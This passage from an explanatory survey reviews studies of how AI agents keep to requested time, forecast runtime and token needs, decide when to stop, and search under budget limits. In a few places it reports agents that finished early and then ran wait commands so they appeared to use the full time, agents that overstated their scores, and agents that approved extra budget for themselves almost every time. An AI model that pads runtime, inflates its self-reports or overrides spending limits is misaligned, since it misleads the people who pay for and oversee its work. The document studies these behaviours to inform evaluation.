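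| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical miss | Within-task slope | Increase in runtime when the request grew 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18× | 0.90 | 12.1× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77× | 0.58 | 5.0× |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86× | 0.24 | 1.9× |

The slope is the exponent b in

T = c × Dᵇ,

where T is how long the agent worked, D is the requested duration, and c is a constant for each task. If b is 1, doubling the request doubles the runtime. If b is 0, the request makes no difference. For Fable, 16 times the requested duration led to only 16^0.24, or 1.9, times the work.

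The comparison has to be within each task because harder tasks had longer requests. An agent that ignored the requests would still tend to work longer on harder tasks. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko pooled all the tasks, Fable's slope looked much better, at 0.59.

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need, so it often missed the requested time. It ran over on 79% of each task's shortest time requests, typically taking 1.8 times as long as asked, and stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after 30% of the requested time.

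Fable responded much more to the requested time on open-ended tasks, where it could always find more to improve or build. Its slope was 0.77 on five such benchmarks and 0.16 on the other 13. On one optimisation problem, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when the prompt asked for 10, 40 and 150. This partly explains why Fable did poorly here while the slightly newer Fable 5.2 used a steady share of its time limit on the open-ended tasks of OWE-Bench.

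Astra's errors were much smaller. Of its 247 misses, 226 were late, most of them on the shortest requests, and it typically ran over by about 15%. A single slow step is enough to miss a 75-second request.

### Is the model or the harness responsible?

Fable ran in a different harness from the other two agents, so Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code. They used 18 exam questions and 16 tasks that required tools, with requests of up to 80 minutes.

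| Agent | Harness | On time | Within-task slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 61% | 0.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Code | 27% | 0.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Codex | 1% | 0.23 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 5% | 0.07 |

On these tasks, changing the model moved the slope by about 0.7, while changing the harness moved either model's slope by only about 0.15. But Astra was on time less than half as often in Claude Code. Some of that drop may have come from the outside provider that handled the swapped runs, because Astra was also on time less often when it used that provider with Codex.

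In the logs, one way Fable lost track of time, even with a working clock, was by starting its count late. It did most of its thinking before it first checked the clock, then counted the requested period from that check, leaving out the time it had already spent. On a chemistry question with a requested time of 75 seconds, it thought for ten minutes, checked the clock "so I can pace this", and answered after 15 minutes.

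### What agents did with the time

An agent that ends on time may have stopped working earlier. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the logs of on-time runs on tasks that required tools. They counted an agent as working if its result changed in the last fifth of the run or it was running a job that the task needed. All four of Fable's on-time runs met this standard, but only 11 of Astra's 49 did.

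In 24 of the other 38 Astra runs, the agent rechecked earlier work, and the rechecking may have been useful. In the remaining 14, it appeared to finish and then ran a command that only waited until the time was up. Sol did the same in 3 of 13 runs. On one exam question, Fable had its answer after about 20 seconds of a 75-second request, then kept checking the clock until the time had passed.

Time used is a poor measure of effort when agents sleep during a run. An agent that finishes in ten minutes and then sleeps for fifty has done the same amount of work as one that finishes in ten minutes and stops. Unless someone reads the logs, the agent that slept appears to have worked for the full hour, and the one that stopped appears to have quit too early.

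Asking for more time usually left the score unchanged. The longest request for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but the score rose on only 23% to 25% of tasks, depending on the agent. It stayed the same on 62% to 64%, which means it fell on roughly 13%. Random variation alone should raise about as many scores as it lowers, so the longer request probably helped on some tasks, but perhaps half of the increases were due to chance.

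Astra gives the better test of extra time because it worked about 12 times as long, although it slept through part of some runs. Fable worked only about twice as long, so we can learn little from its scores about what 16 times as much work would achieve. Scores couldn't rise on tasks where an agent had already earned full marks with the shortest request.

In some cases, agents scored much higher when asked to work longer. Fable scored 36% on one desktop task when the prompt asked for 15 minutes and 100% when it asked for 60. But each agent ran only once per task and duration, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from asking for more time.

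### Can agents predict how long a task will take?

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko next asked each agent how many minutes a task would take. In a separate session, they let the agent do the task with no requested duration or time limit, and compared the estimate with the actual time.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median runtime | Forecasts that were too high | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 2.6× |
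| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 2.9× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3.8× |

Fable predicted its own runtime best but was the worst at working for a requested time. Astra kept to requested times to within about 18%, but its runtime predictions were off by a factor of nearly three. Keeping to a given time and predicting how long a task will take seem to be different abilities. An agent can keep to a time by repeatedly checking a clock, but predicting one requires judging work it hasn't done yet.

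Forecasts rose with the length of the task. Sol's main problem was that it overestimated by a fairly constant factor of about three. A harness could in principle correct this by dividing each forecast by three, though individual forecasts would still be unreliable.

Earlier models did worse at forecasting how long they would work on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program using only its compiled version and documentation. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both forecast about 90 minutes for most tasks, and neither adjusted its forecast much for the particular program. Opus worked for an average of 85 minutes, so its forecasts looked accurate on average, while GPT-5.5 finished in an average of 17.5 minutes.

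In a later preliminary test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 made forecasts from the task description alone, then with the documentation, and then with a chance to explore the program. The added information didn't consistently make their forecasts more accurate, and Sol's became longer with each addition.

An agent also needs to know how good its current result is. In the same preliminary studies, agents estimated their scores on hidden tests. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points. Sol estimated scores in the mid-90s for several runs that had passed fewer than half the tests. Opus 5 usually underestimated its score by more than 10 points.

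These errors could affect when an agent stops even if it knows exactly how much time is left. An agent that thinks it has scored 95% has little reason to spend another hour on the task. One that underrates its own good work may keep changing it and make it worse.

### Can agents tell how long they have worked?

Agents estimate elapsed time well when they can see evidence of it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took finished runs of 23 tasks from each agent and asked how long the run had taken. They repeated the question under five conditions, each giving the agent less to go on:

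1. the original session, with its tools and a tool that reported the elapsed time;
2. the original session, with only its ordinary tools;
3. the original session, with no tools;
4. a reconstructed transcript, with no tools;
5. the same transcript with timestamps and other time cues removed.

The agents' estimates were almost exact when they had the elapsed-time tool, and changed little over the next three conditions, even when the agents had no tools. When the researchers removed the time cues, Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to a factor of 5.38, and the other two agents' errors reached a factor of about 2.6.

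Short science questions caused most of the error for Sol and Astra. Without those questions, estimates in the last condition were typically off by a factor of 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable. Longer tasks leave more evidence of how much work an agent has done, even when the log contains no reference to time.

The number of events in a log can predict an agent's runtime about as well as the agent's own estimate. In a preliminary study of 200 runs per harness, the number of visible events correlated with runtime at 0.91 in Claude Code, while the agents' estimates correlated at 0.86. In Codex, the figures were 0.52 and 0.48. The agents may have been using the length of the log as a clue, although the correlations don't prove it.

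This suggests that in long runs, an agent that doesn't check a clock may lose track of how long it has worked if compaction replaces its timestamped log with a summary that omits the timestamps. *AgentTime* didn't test that case.

### Can agents tell what a task still needs?

Lin and colleagues tested whether agents could estimate how much more they would need to use to finish a task. They recorded complete runs, then replayed each one up to the end of a turn, showed the same model its usage so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model had to give a range or declare that success within the budget was impossible. They repeated this after every turn except the last, but used only a sample of turns for long coding runs.

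If a run has used C(k) tokens by turn k and uses C(T) in total, the correct answer at turn k is

R(k) = C(T) − C(k).

When a run succeeded, a range from L to H scored 1 − (H − L)/R(k), with a minimum of zero, if it contained R(k), the number of tokens the run had yet to use. Otherwise it scored zero. For example, if a run has used 800 tokens and will use 2,000 in total, R(k) is 1,200. A range of 1,000 to 1,400 scores 0.67. A range of 500 to 900 scores zero because it is too low, which Lin and colleagues call an optimistic miss.

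Asking about a recorded run doesn't use up the run's budget or change what the agent does. But it shows only whether a model can estimate its needs when asked. The model may not do so while working.

The test covered five models: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant and the open-weight Qwen3-235B. The tasks were Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), search questions, software bugs and a simulated warehouse business. In the warehouse task, the models estimated money, time and storage space instead of tokens.

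All five models underestimated the remaining budget more often than they overestimated it, on all four kinds of task. The weaker models tended to be more optimistic. The best result was Gemini's on the warehouse task, where only 50% of its estimated ranges contained the correct answer. The correlation between how well a model did a task and how well it estimated how much budget the task would use was only about 0.35.

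The models also predicted failure late. On runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when little budget was left to save or to spend on a different approach.

Seeing more of a run didn't always improve a model's judgement. Gemini became much better at predicting success on the puzzles once it had seen some progress, but Qwen became worse on the software bugs. In the warehouse, projecting from past spending often estimated the remaining cost about as well as the models did. The models were usually better at estimating storage space.

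### Stopping when the agent predicts failure

A harness could use even these imperfect predictions to end runs that are likely to fail. The policy mentioned earlier does this by stopping a run the first time the model predicts that success is impossible. Lin and colleagues applied it to recorded runs and calculated that it would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model.

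The results varied much more by task. The ranges in this table cover the five models. A false alarm is a prediction of failure made at any point in a run that later succeeded.

| Task | Tokens saved on failed runs | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search questions | 0–19% | 0–1% |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 0–2% |
| Software bugs | 7–51% | 0% |
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 4–15% |

Of the 562 false alarms, 545 came from the warehouse tasks. These tasks have no natural threshold for success, so Lin and colleagues set targets for money and resources and made half of them impossible to reach. The overall figures therefore depend partly on how often they made a task impossible. The software bug tasks are closer to everyday use, and the policy caused no false alarms on them, but each model had only 18 to 40 failed runs on these tasks.

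These savings also leave out the tokens a harness would use to ask for a prediction after every turn. The whole budget was only 2,500 or 3,500 tokens on the puzzles and search questions, so these requests could use up a large part of it. They would use a relatively small share of a run of millions of tokens.

Training can improve some of these judgements. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, on examples from Sokoban. Its accuracy at predicting whether a run would succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90%. The initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the improvement probably came from learning the required answer format.

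Estimating the amount was harder. After further training with reinforcement learning, the model's ranges still contained the correct answer only 47% of the time. In tests with other models and tasks, models trained on one task and tested on another earned only 17% to 36% of the reward they earned on the original task. A model trained to estimate how much budget a puzzle needs may therefore need new training to do the same for software repair.

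### Agents that approve their own overspending

Knowing how much budget is left helps only if the agent acts on it. Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* describes experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 repaired bugs with an initial allowance of 50,000 tokens. Ramp sells software for controlling company spending, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that businesses need controls outside the agent.

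Ramp first put a live token count in the agent's prompt, with a warning that exceeding the budget would fail the task. Across more than 14,000 messages from several model families, the agents never mentioned the budget, and their token use and success rates barely changed. Lowering the score as agents used more tokens made no visible difference either. When Ramp added a tool for requesting more budget, the agents never used it in more than 5,000 turns.

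In the countdown experiment by Nabi and colleagues, repair agents also did no better with a running token count. In the negotiation experiment by Sehgal and colleagues, however, a countdown helped agents reach a deal in time. A negotiator can save time by accepting an offer, while a coding agent may have no way to find a bug using fewer tokens.

Ramp then paused the agent at 50,000 tokens and required it to approve more budget or end the run. The agent approved more budget 97% of the time when the prompt presented approval as the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented the choices neutrally. Ramp doesn't say how many decisions these percentages are based on, but the difference suggests that the wording had a substantial effect.

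A high approval rate doesn't prove that the agent misjudged its chances. The agent faced no penalty for using extra tokens, and stopping guaranteed that it would fail a task it had been told to finish. Even with a 5% chance of success, approval was the better choice for completing the task, though it could still be a bad choice for the person paying.

To include that cost, Ramp had a second model decide whether to approve more budget, based on the task, the tokens used, the files changed and the tests run. Denying always earned half a point, while approving earned one point if the run later succeeded and nothing if it failed. The model should therefore approve only when the chance of success is above one half.

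Ramp asked six models whether to approve more budget for 100 paused runs, half of which would succeed with it. The models were right in 49% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Ramp says that four of the six approved almost every time, but its accuracy figures imply that those four approved only 53% to 59% of the runs. The evidence that a separate model is poor at judging which runs need more budget is therefore stronger than the evidence that it almost always approves.

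When Ramp told the models each task's chance of success, all six chose correctly every time. They could apply the rule but couldn't reliably estimate that chance from the state of the work. Incorrect advice from a supposed colleague also reduced their accuracy to between 6% and 52%. A separate approver may remove the agent's incentive to keep its own run going, but the approver still needs good evidence about whether more work will help.

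### Why some estimates are too high and others too low

The agents in *AgentTime* usually overestimated how long a task would take, while those tested by Lin and colleagues underestimated how many tokens they would use. The units may explain part of the difference. Models learn from text in which people say how many hours or days a job takes, but people rarely measure their work in tokens. The two studies also tested different models, and Lin and colleagues used settings with little or no reasoning.

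How each study measured the correct answer may matter just as much. *AgentTime* compared forecasts with how long the agent chose to work, which can be less than the task needed. In one of its preliminary ProgramBench studies, Sol often stopped after about 30 minutes and passed an average of 82% of the tests. Opus 5 worked for a median of 93 minutes and passed 96.8%. If Sol had forecast 90 minutes and stopped after 30, its forecast would count as three times too high, even if a good solution needed 90.

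Lin and colleagues' recorded runs can have the opposite effect, making a reasonable estimate of the budget needed for success look too low, because an agent that gets stuck may keep running until it reaches a limit. The two studies can therefore disagree about whether agents estimate too high or too low, and both can still be correct.

Neither study shows how often bad estimates cause agents to stop too early or go over budget, because neither changed an agent's estimate mid-task while keeping its real budget fixed. Cognition came closest when it made the window appear larger. A better experiment would give agents long tasks with the same enforced limit and randomly show them an accurate, low or high count of the remaining budget. If agents shown a low count skipped useful tests and those shown a high count were cut off more often, the false counts would be the cause. Nabi and colleagues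 found no such effect when they understated a token budget, but their short repair tasks left agents little to plan.

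## Do tight budgets make search shallow, and does more budget deepen it?

A tight budget makes search shallower when it cuts runs off, but a larger budget doesn't necessarily make search deeper. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) let web-search agents make up to 100 searches per question. With that limit, the best-studied agent made about 14 searches on average and was barely more accurate than with a limit of 50. Accuracy rose when the researchers added a running count of the remaining budget and advice on how to use it, and in some tests the agents made almost no extra tool calls.

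### Measuring the depth of a search

Researchers can measure search depth by counting an agent's tool calls, the distinct approaches it tries, or the checks it makes before accepting an answer. They can also record when its result last improved. Liu and Zhu (2026) found in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* that all of these measures can mislead. They tested six open-weight agents on 830 difficult questions, which the agents answered by searching a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People had already marked which documents were relevant to each question. Each run could last up to 128 turns or 150 minutes.

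The number of tool calls is a poor measure of what an agent found. GLM 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 74.1%, with a median of 14 searches per question, while gpt-oss-120b had the lowest, 38.0%, with 33. Depending on the agent, 78% to 94% of searches turned up no new relevant document. Agents probably search longer when a question is going badly, so these figures don't show that searching less would help.

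Liu and Zhu counted a query as a new approach if its words overlapped less than 25% with those of the previous query. Agents that changed approach more often weren't clearly more accurate. On one question, Kimi K2.6 ran 90 searches, 54 of which counted as new approaches, and never found the answer. Word overlap is a crude test, because a reworded query can be counted as a new approach, while a query that pursues a different lead can be missed if only one name in a long query has changed.

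The number of searches doesn't show how well an agent searched. One question asked for the official bird of a state described only through clues. GLM 5.1 misread the clue about a neighbouring country, settled on Uttarakhand in India, interpreted all the other clues to fit, and reported a Himalayan bird. Kimi K2.6 worked through candidate states, testing the clues on each, and correctly arrived at Idaho in the US. The two agents made 38 and 37 searches, respectively.

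Let E be the set of documents relevant to a question, and Cₖ the ones the agent has found by its k-th search. Recall is the share found so far, |Cₖ| / |E|. If the agent makes M searches and recall last rises at search k*, the final M − k* searches found no new relevant documents.

The median k*, the last search that found new evidence, was between 3 and 9 for every agent. The median number of searches after k* ranged from 1 for GLM 5.1 to 19 for gpt-oss-120b. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones, but their last new evidence came only 0.6 to 6.7 searches later than in correct runs. This measure can't show whether the agent should have stopped at k*, because the agent couldn't have known that nothing more would turn up. An early k* could also mean either that the agent had found everything it needed or that it was stuck.

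Recall predicted accuracy much better than the number of searches did. On the 366 questions where some agents found a document sufficient for the answer and others didn't, those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the rest. But measuring recall requires someone to label the relevant documents in advance, so it is rarely possible outside a benchmark.

Agents also fail after finding the evidence. For five of the six agents, 52% to 64% of failures came from runs that never found a sufficient document. In the rest, the agent had found at least one and still gave a wrong answer or none. More searching would probably do little for many of those runs.

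Liu and Zhu also estimated how many correct answers the agents would have kept under a tighter limit. They would have kept at most 86% to 92% with a cap of 20 searches, and at most 97% to 99.8% with a cap of 40. These are upper bounds because an agent stopped at the cap might not have given the answer it eventually reached. A cap of 20 would have made search too shallow for some questions, while few correct answers depended on searches after the fortieth.

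Searching too much hurt one agent, Tongyi DeepResearch. It ended 38% of its runs without an answer, mostly because its context window overflowed. Lists of search results took up 85% of its context, far more than the documents it opened. In many of the runs that ended without an answer, it had already found a document containing the answer.

### What agents did with a larger limit

Liu and colleagues tested agents on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that usually take persistent browsing to find. The agents could search the web and open pages, with a separate limit on each. The standard agent used ReAct, a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. It wasn't told how much budget it had left.

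| Model | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Average searches | Average pages opened | Questions that reached the search limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 9.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 12.4% | 14.0 | 1.3 | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 9.0% | 22.8 | 1.0 | 42.8% |
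| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 9.7% | 28.9 | 1.2 | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 10.0% | 29.9 | 1.4 | 2.6% |

With a limit of 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro left 86% of its searches and nearly 99% of its page visits unused, and Flash left 70% of its searches unused. According to Liu and colleagues, the agents stopped because they thought they had a good enough answer or were stuck, without knowing they could continue.

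But an agent that doesn't know its limit can't respond to a change in it, so raising the limit affects only runs that would have reached the old limit. At a limit of 50, that was 0.8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs. Doubling the limit could therefore raise its accuracy by at most 0.8 points, apart from random variation, and it rose by 0.2. The plateau shows that the agent usually stopped by itself long before the limit, so it isn't evidence that the limit made its search shallow.

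The tightest limit did make search shallower. With 10 searches allowed, Gemini 2.5 Pro made 44% fewer searches than with 50, and its accuracy was 2.1 points lower. That loss is fairly small compared with the variation between repeated runs, which was about ±1.2 points at the limit of 100.

The experiment used 2025 models with little or no room to reason before acting. Newer agents appear to search more by default. Liu and Zhu ran four agents on 200 BrowseComp questions with open-web search, and the agents averaged about 65 to 81 tool calls per question. GLM 5.1 made the fewest calls and had the highest accuracy, 64.0%. These agents used a different harness and search service from those in the experiment, so the newer models may not account for the whole difference.

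### How the Budget Tracker changes a search

The Budget Tracker is a small addition to the standard agent. After each tool result, it adds a count of the searches and page visits used and remaining. The prompt also contains advice that depends on the share of the budget left.

| Budget remaining | Advice on searches | Advice on pages | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3–5 varied searches at once | Up to 2–3 | Explore broadly |
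| 30–70% | 2–3 precise searches | 1–2 | Fill the main gaps |
| 10–30% | 1 focused search | At most 1 | Check one fact or answer |
| Below 10% | 1 only if essential | 1 only if essential | Answer |

An agent with 100 searches stays in the top band for its first 30, while an agent with 10 leaves it after 3. The prompt therefore includes a search strategy as well as a budget figure, because agents with larger budgets are instructed to explore for longer.

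At a limit of 100, the tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions. Several gains were no larger than the variation between runs, but if the tracker made no difference, all nine scores would rise by chance only about once in 500 experiments.

With a limit of 10 on BrowseComp, the tracker did make Gemini 2.5 Pro search somewhat more deeply, mainly because the agent read more of the pages it found. It made 8% more searches and opened 82% more pages than without the tracker, and its accuracy rose from 10.3% to 12.8%. It cost 31% more per question than the standard agent with the same limit, but 31% less than the standard agent with a limit of 100, whose accuracy it matched.

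Liu and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash on simulated customer service for a shop, and with Gemini 3 Flash Preview on repairs to real software from SWE-bench Verified. These agents had one limit covering all tool calls.

| Task | Limit | Success, standard | Success, tracker | Calls used, standard | Calls used, tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% | 6.3 | 5.4 |
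| Customer service | 30 | 59.0% | 61.4% | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Customer service | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Software repair | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% | 46.0 | 45.7 |
| Software repair | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 53.6 | 55.1 |

The tight limit clearly held the standard agent back on software repair. It used an average of 92% of its 50 calls, so many runs must have reached the limit or come close, and ten more calls raised its success rate to 53.2%. The tracker raised the rate slightly more without adding any calls. Agents that could see the limit approaching probably paced themselves better and submitted a repair in time, rather than searching more deeply.

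In customer service, the standard agent's results were identical at limits of 30 and 50 calls, presumably because no run needed more than 30. The tracker still added 4.2 points at the higher limit, with only 0.2 more calls per task.

Nabi and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit from announcing a cap or showing a countdown, perhaps because their repair agents had little to plan. The advice that Budget Tracker adds to its count may also explain the difference. Liu and colleagues did not test the count and the advice separately, nor did they test an unrelated message of the same length.

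We therefore can't conclude that not knowing their budget makes agents search shallowly. The web-search agents stopped early without that information, and the combined prompt changed how they used their calls. But an instruction to read more pages might have had the same effect without mentioning a budget.

In another of the team's experiments, each time an agent proposed an answer, the researchers told it that it still had budget and should explore different sources. The standard agent's accuracy rose and then levelled off, while agents with the tracker improved further. Because the message both disclosed that budget remained and asked for more work, this experiment also doesn't show which of the two helped.

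### Checking answers with BATS

Liu and colleagues also built a larger system called BATS, short for Budget Aware Test-time Scaling. It works through the following steps:

1. The agent divides the clues in the question into broad ones that can produce candidates and narrow ones that can test a candidate.
2. It writes a branching plan, marks each step as pending, done, partly done or failed, and records the searches and page visits each step used.
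3. It searches and updates the plan, with the tracker showing the remaining budget after each tool result.
4. When the agent proposes an answer, a separate prompt asks the model to check every clue and mark it as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify.
5. The model then accepts the answer, continues on the same path, or switches to another. It should continue only if the path is promising and enough budget remains.
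6. After an accepted answer or a switch, BATS summarises the work so far and starts a new attempt.
7. When either budget runs out, a model chooses among the accepted answers. If there are none, BATS returns the latest proposed answer.

Using Gemini 2.5 Pro with a limit of 100 calls per tool, BATS answered 24.6% of BrowseComp questions correctly, almost twice the standard agent's 12.6%. We can trace the gain by comparing versions of BATS with different parts.

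| Version | Accuracy | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 12.6% | – |
| With the Budget Tracker | 14.6% | 2.0 points |
| With planning and checking, stopping at the first accepted answer | 18.7% | 4.1 points |
| With new attempts until the budget runs out | 24.6% | 5.9 points |

About half of the improvement therefore came from making more attempts after one answer had passed the check. The version that stops at the first accepted answer fell from 18.7% to 15.4% without the check, and to 17.0% without the planning step.

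BATS also used far more resources. To compare systems by what they cost, Liu and colleagues convert tokens and tool calls into money:

C(x) = c_token(x) + Σᵢ cᵢ(x) × Pᵢ,

where x is a question, c_token(x) is the price of the tokens the model reads and writes, cᵢ(x) is the number of calls to tool i, and Pᵢ is the price of one call. The team set the price of a search or page visit at a tenth of a cent.

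At a limit of 100, the standard agent made 15.6 calls per question. The calls cost about 1.6 cents and the tokens about 8.3 cents, for a total of 9.9 cents. A limit on searches therefore saves money mostly by reducing how much the model reads and writes. BATS made about 101 calls and cost around $1.10 per question, 11 times as much as the standard agent.

Most of the doubling in accuracy therefore required extra spending. A better comparison is with many standard runs whose answers are put to a vote, since these can cost the same amount. On the Chinese version of BrowseComp, BATS reached just over 37% accuracy for about $0.23 per question when it stopped at its first accepted answer. Voting cost more than $0.50 per question for a similar result.

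BATS also used a larger limit when the standard agent didn't. On the Chinese questions, the standard agent's accuracy stayed at 30.7% for every limit of 30 or more, and it opened fewer than 0.1 pages per question. BATS improved from 29.8% with a limit of 3 to 37.4% with a limit of 200, while making more searches and opening more pages. This is the study's best evidence that more budget can deepen a search, but only in a system that tells the model how much budget remains and makes it check its answer before stopping.

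### When the harness directs the search

In BATS, the model decides how to use the budget. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of that decision to the harness. Its method, Budget-Aware Value Tree search (BAVT), keeps several lines of work open and chooses which to extend.

After each step, the model scores how much that step added to what it already had. Li and colleagues ask for the change because models tend to give their own work too high a score overall. The harness adds the change to the previous score and applies fixed rules:

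- If the score did not rise, it tries a different direction.
- If the score rose but is below a threshold, it continues in the same direction.
- If the score reached the threshold, it asks the model to answer.

The remaining budget determines how strongly the harness favours the best line of work. If r is the share left of whichever budget is closer to running out, the chance of extending a line with score V is proportional to

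V^(1/r).

The harness explores widely at first and concentrates on the most promising line as its budget runs down. If one line has a score of 0.8 and another 0.4, it chooses the better line 67% of the time with the full budget left, 80% with half left, and 99.9% with a tenth left.

Li and colleagues report that, on questions that require combining several facts, this method did better with a small budget than parallel runs did with four times the resources. They also prove that it will very probably reach an answer within a finite budget, but not that the answer will be right. The harness also depends on the model's scores, so the search will still go in the wrong direction if the model rates a useless step highly.

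Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, added a controller to the same tree search. Before each step, it scores three possible actions: search, break the question into parts, or answer. The score of an action k is

r(k) = max(0, u(k)) / (d(k) + ε),

where u(k) is the expected progress minus a penalty that grows as the budget shrinks, d(k) reflects the action's cost, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Further rules can block an answer that has too little support.

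In an invented example, searching has u = 0.6 and d = 1, which gives it a score of about 0.6. Answering scores 0.4, so the controller searches. Near the end of the budget, a larger penalty cuts u for searching to 0.3, and the controller answers even if the evidence hasn't changed.

Fang and colleagues tested this on four sets of questions with Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.5-122B and GPT-5.4-Mini. Their budgets were tiny, from one tool call and 100 tokens of output to three calls and 500 tokens. Any run that exceeded either limit counted as a failure. The table shows Qwen3-32B's average F1 scores over the four sets. F1 measures how closely the words in an answer match the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

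| Tool calls | Output tokens | Fang and colleagues' method | BATS | BAVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 500 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

BATS's score rose from 0.06 to 0.53 without an extra tool call, because the output limit increased from 200 to 300 tokens. Its low scores at the smaller budgets mostly reflect how many runs exceeded the limit, so we can't tell from them whether it chose its searches badly. At the two larger budgets, BATS scored higher than BAVT on all four sets of questions, so giving the harness control over the search was not always better than leaving the decision to the model.

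In a test of Qwen3-32B with two calls and 300 tokens, removing any one of four components from the new controller lowered its average to about BAVT's level or below. Removing the penalty for a shrinking budget lowered it the most. Results with Qwen3.5-122B were more mixed, and BATS or BAVT led on several sets at the larger budgets.

Fang and colleagues conclude that more budget isn't always better, because extra searches can be redundant and can make the final answer worse. In one series on the Bamboogle question set, their method scored 0.60 at the third budget level and 0.56 at the highest. But in their main results for Qwen3-32B, the score on the same set rose from 0.53 to 0.62. Those results include 60 budget increases across five methods and four question sets, and the score fell after only one of them, by 0.01.

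Their conclusion may hold for longer searches, where an agent can bury useful evidence under irrelevant results, as Tongyi DeepResearch often did. Budgets of one to three tool calls are too small to test it properly, because at that size more budget mainly lets an agent finish.

### More attempts or deeper ones

A larger total budget can allow a longer run or more runs. Extra runs can raise the best score even if each one is as shallow as before, so a rising score doesn't show that agents are searching more deeply.

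METR's *RE-Bench* (2024) compared AI agents with human experts on seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. The researchers divided each agent's total time among several attempts and kept the best result. With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours, and twice as high with 32 hours spread over several attempts. These agents used 2024 models. On OWE-Bench, the much newer Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did better with one full-length run than with two half-length ones.

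Joel Becker argued in 2026 that agents' scores keep rising with more attempts. Whether those attempts are a better use of the budget than a longer run depends on how much an agent can achieve in a short one. Let G(t) be the chance that a single run of length t succeeds. If k runs divide a total time T and succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − G(T/k))ᵏ.

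The short runs are better when G(T/k) is greater than 1 − (1 − G(T))^(1/k). Suppose an eight-hour run succeeds half the time. Eight one-hour runs will do better if each has more than an 8.3% chance of succeeding. But if the task needs two hours of continuous work, one-hour runs will never succeed.

The calculation assumes that someone can recognise the successful run and that the runs don't all fail for the same reason. But an agent that misreads a clue once may well misread it every time. Using different models can help. Liu and Zhu found 68 questions that Kimi K2.6 answered correctly and GLM 5.1 got wrong. Choosing the right answer whenever either model had it would have scored 82.3%, compared with 74.1% for GLM 5.1 alone, without either agent searching more deeply.

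The repeated attempts in BATS combine the two approaches. Each starts afresh but, unlike an independent run, includes a summary of what earlier attempts tried and why they failed, so the agent can avoid repeating their mistakes.

More time is unlikely to help an agent that abandons work with plenty of time left. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, one agent dropped six approaches with more than 100 hours remaining. *InnovatorBench* (2025), a benchmark of research tasks on language models, lists impatience among agents' failures and describes a case with about 21 hours left. A new attempt might give such an agent a better idea, but it could end just as early.

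## How can a budget effect be told apart from other causes of failure?

A run that ends at its limit may have failed for some other reason. To test whether the budget was the cause, an evaluator has to change it, keep everything else the same, and see whether the result changes. In *ResearchGym* (2026), Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan tried this with agents doing machine-learning research, giving the best run on each of five tasks another 12 hours and $10. The results didn't improve. However, they didn't extend the weaker runs, many of which had more room to improve.

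### A procedure in six steps

The first step needs only good records. The others need new runs.

1. Record why each run ended and how much of every budget remained. If an agent submitted its work with half its time, tokens and money unused, a cutoff can't explain the failure. The agent may still have planned around a limit in its prompt or misjudged how much it had left.

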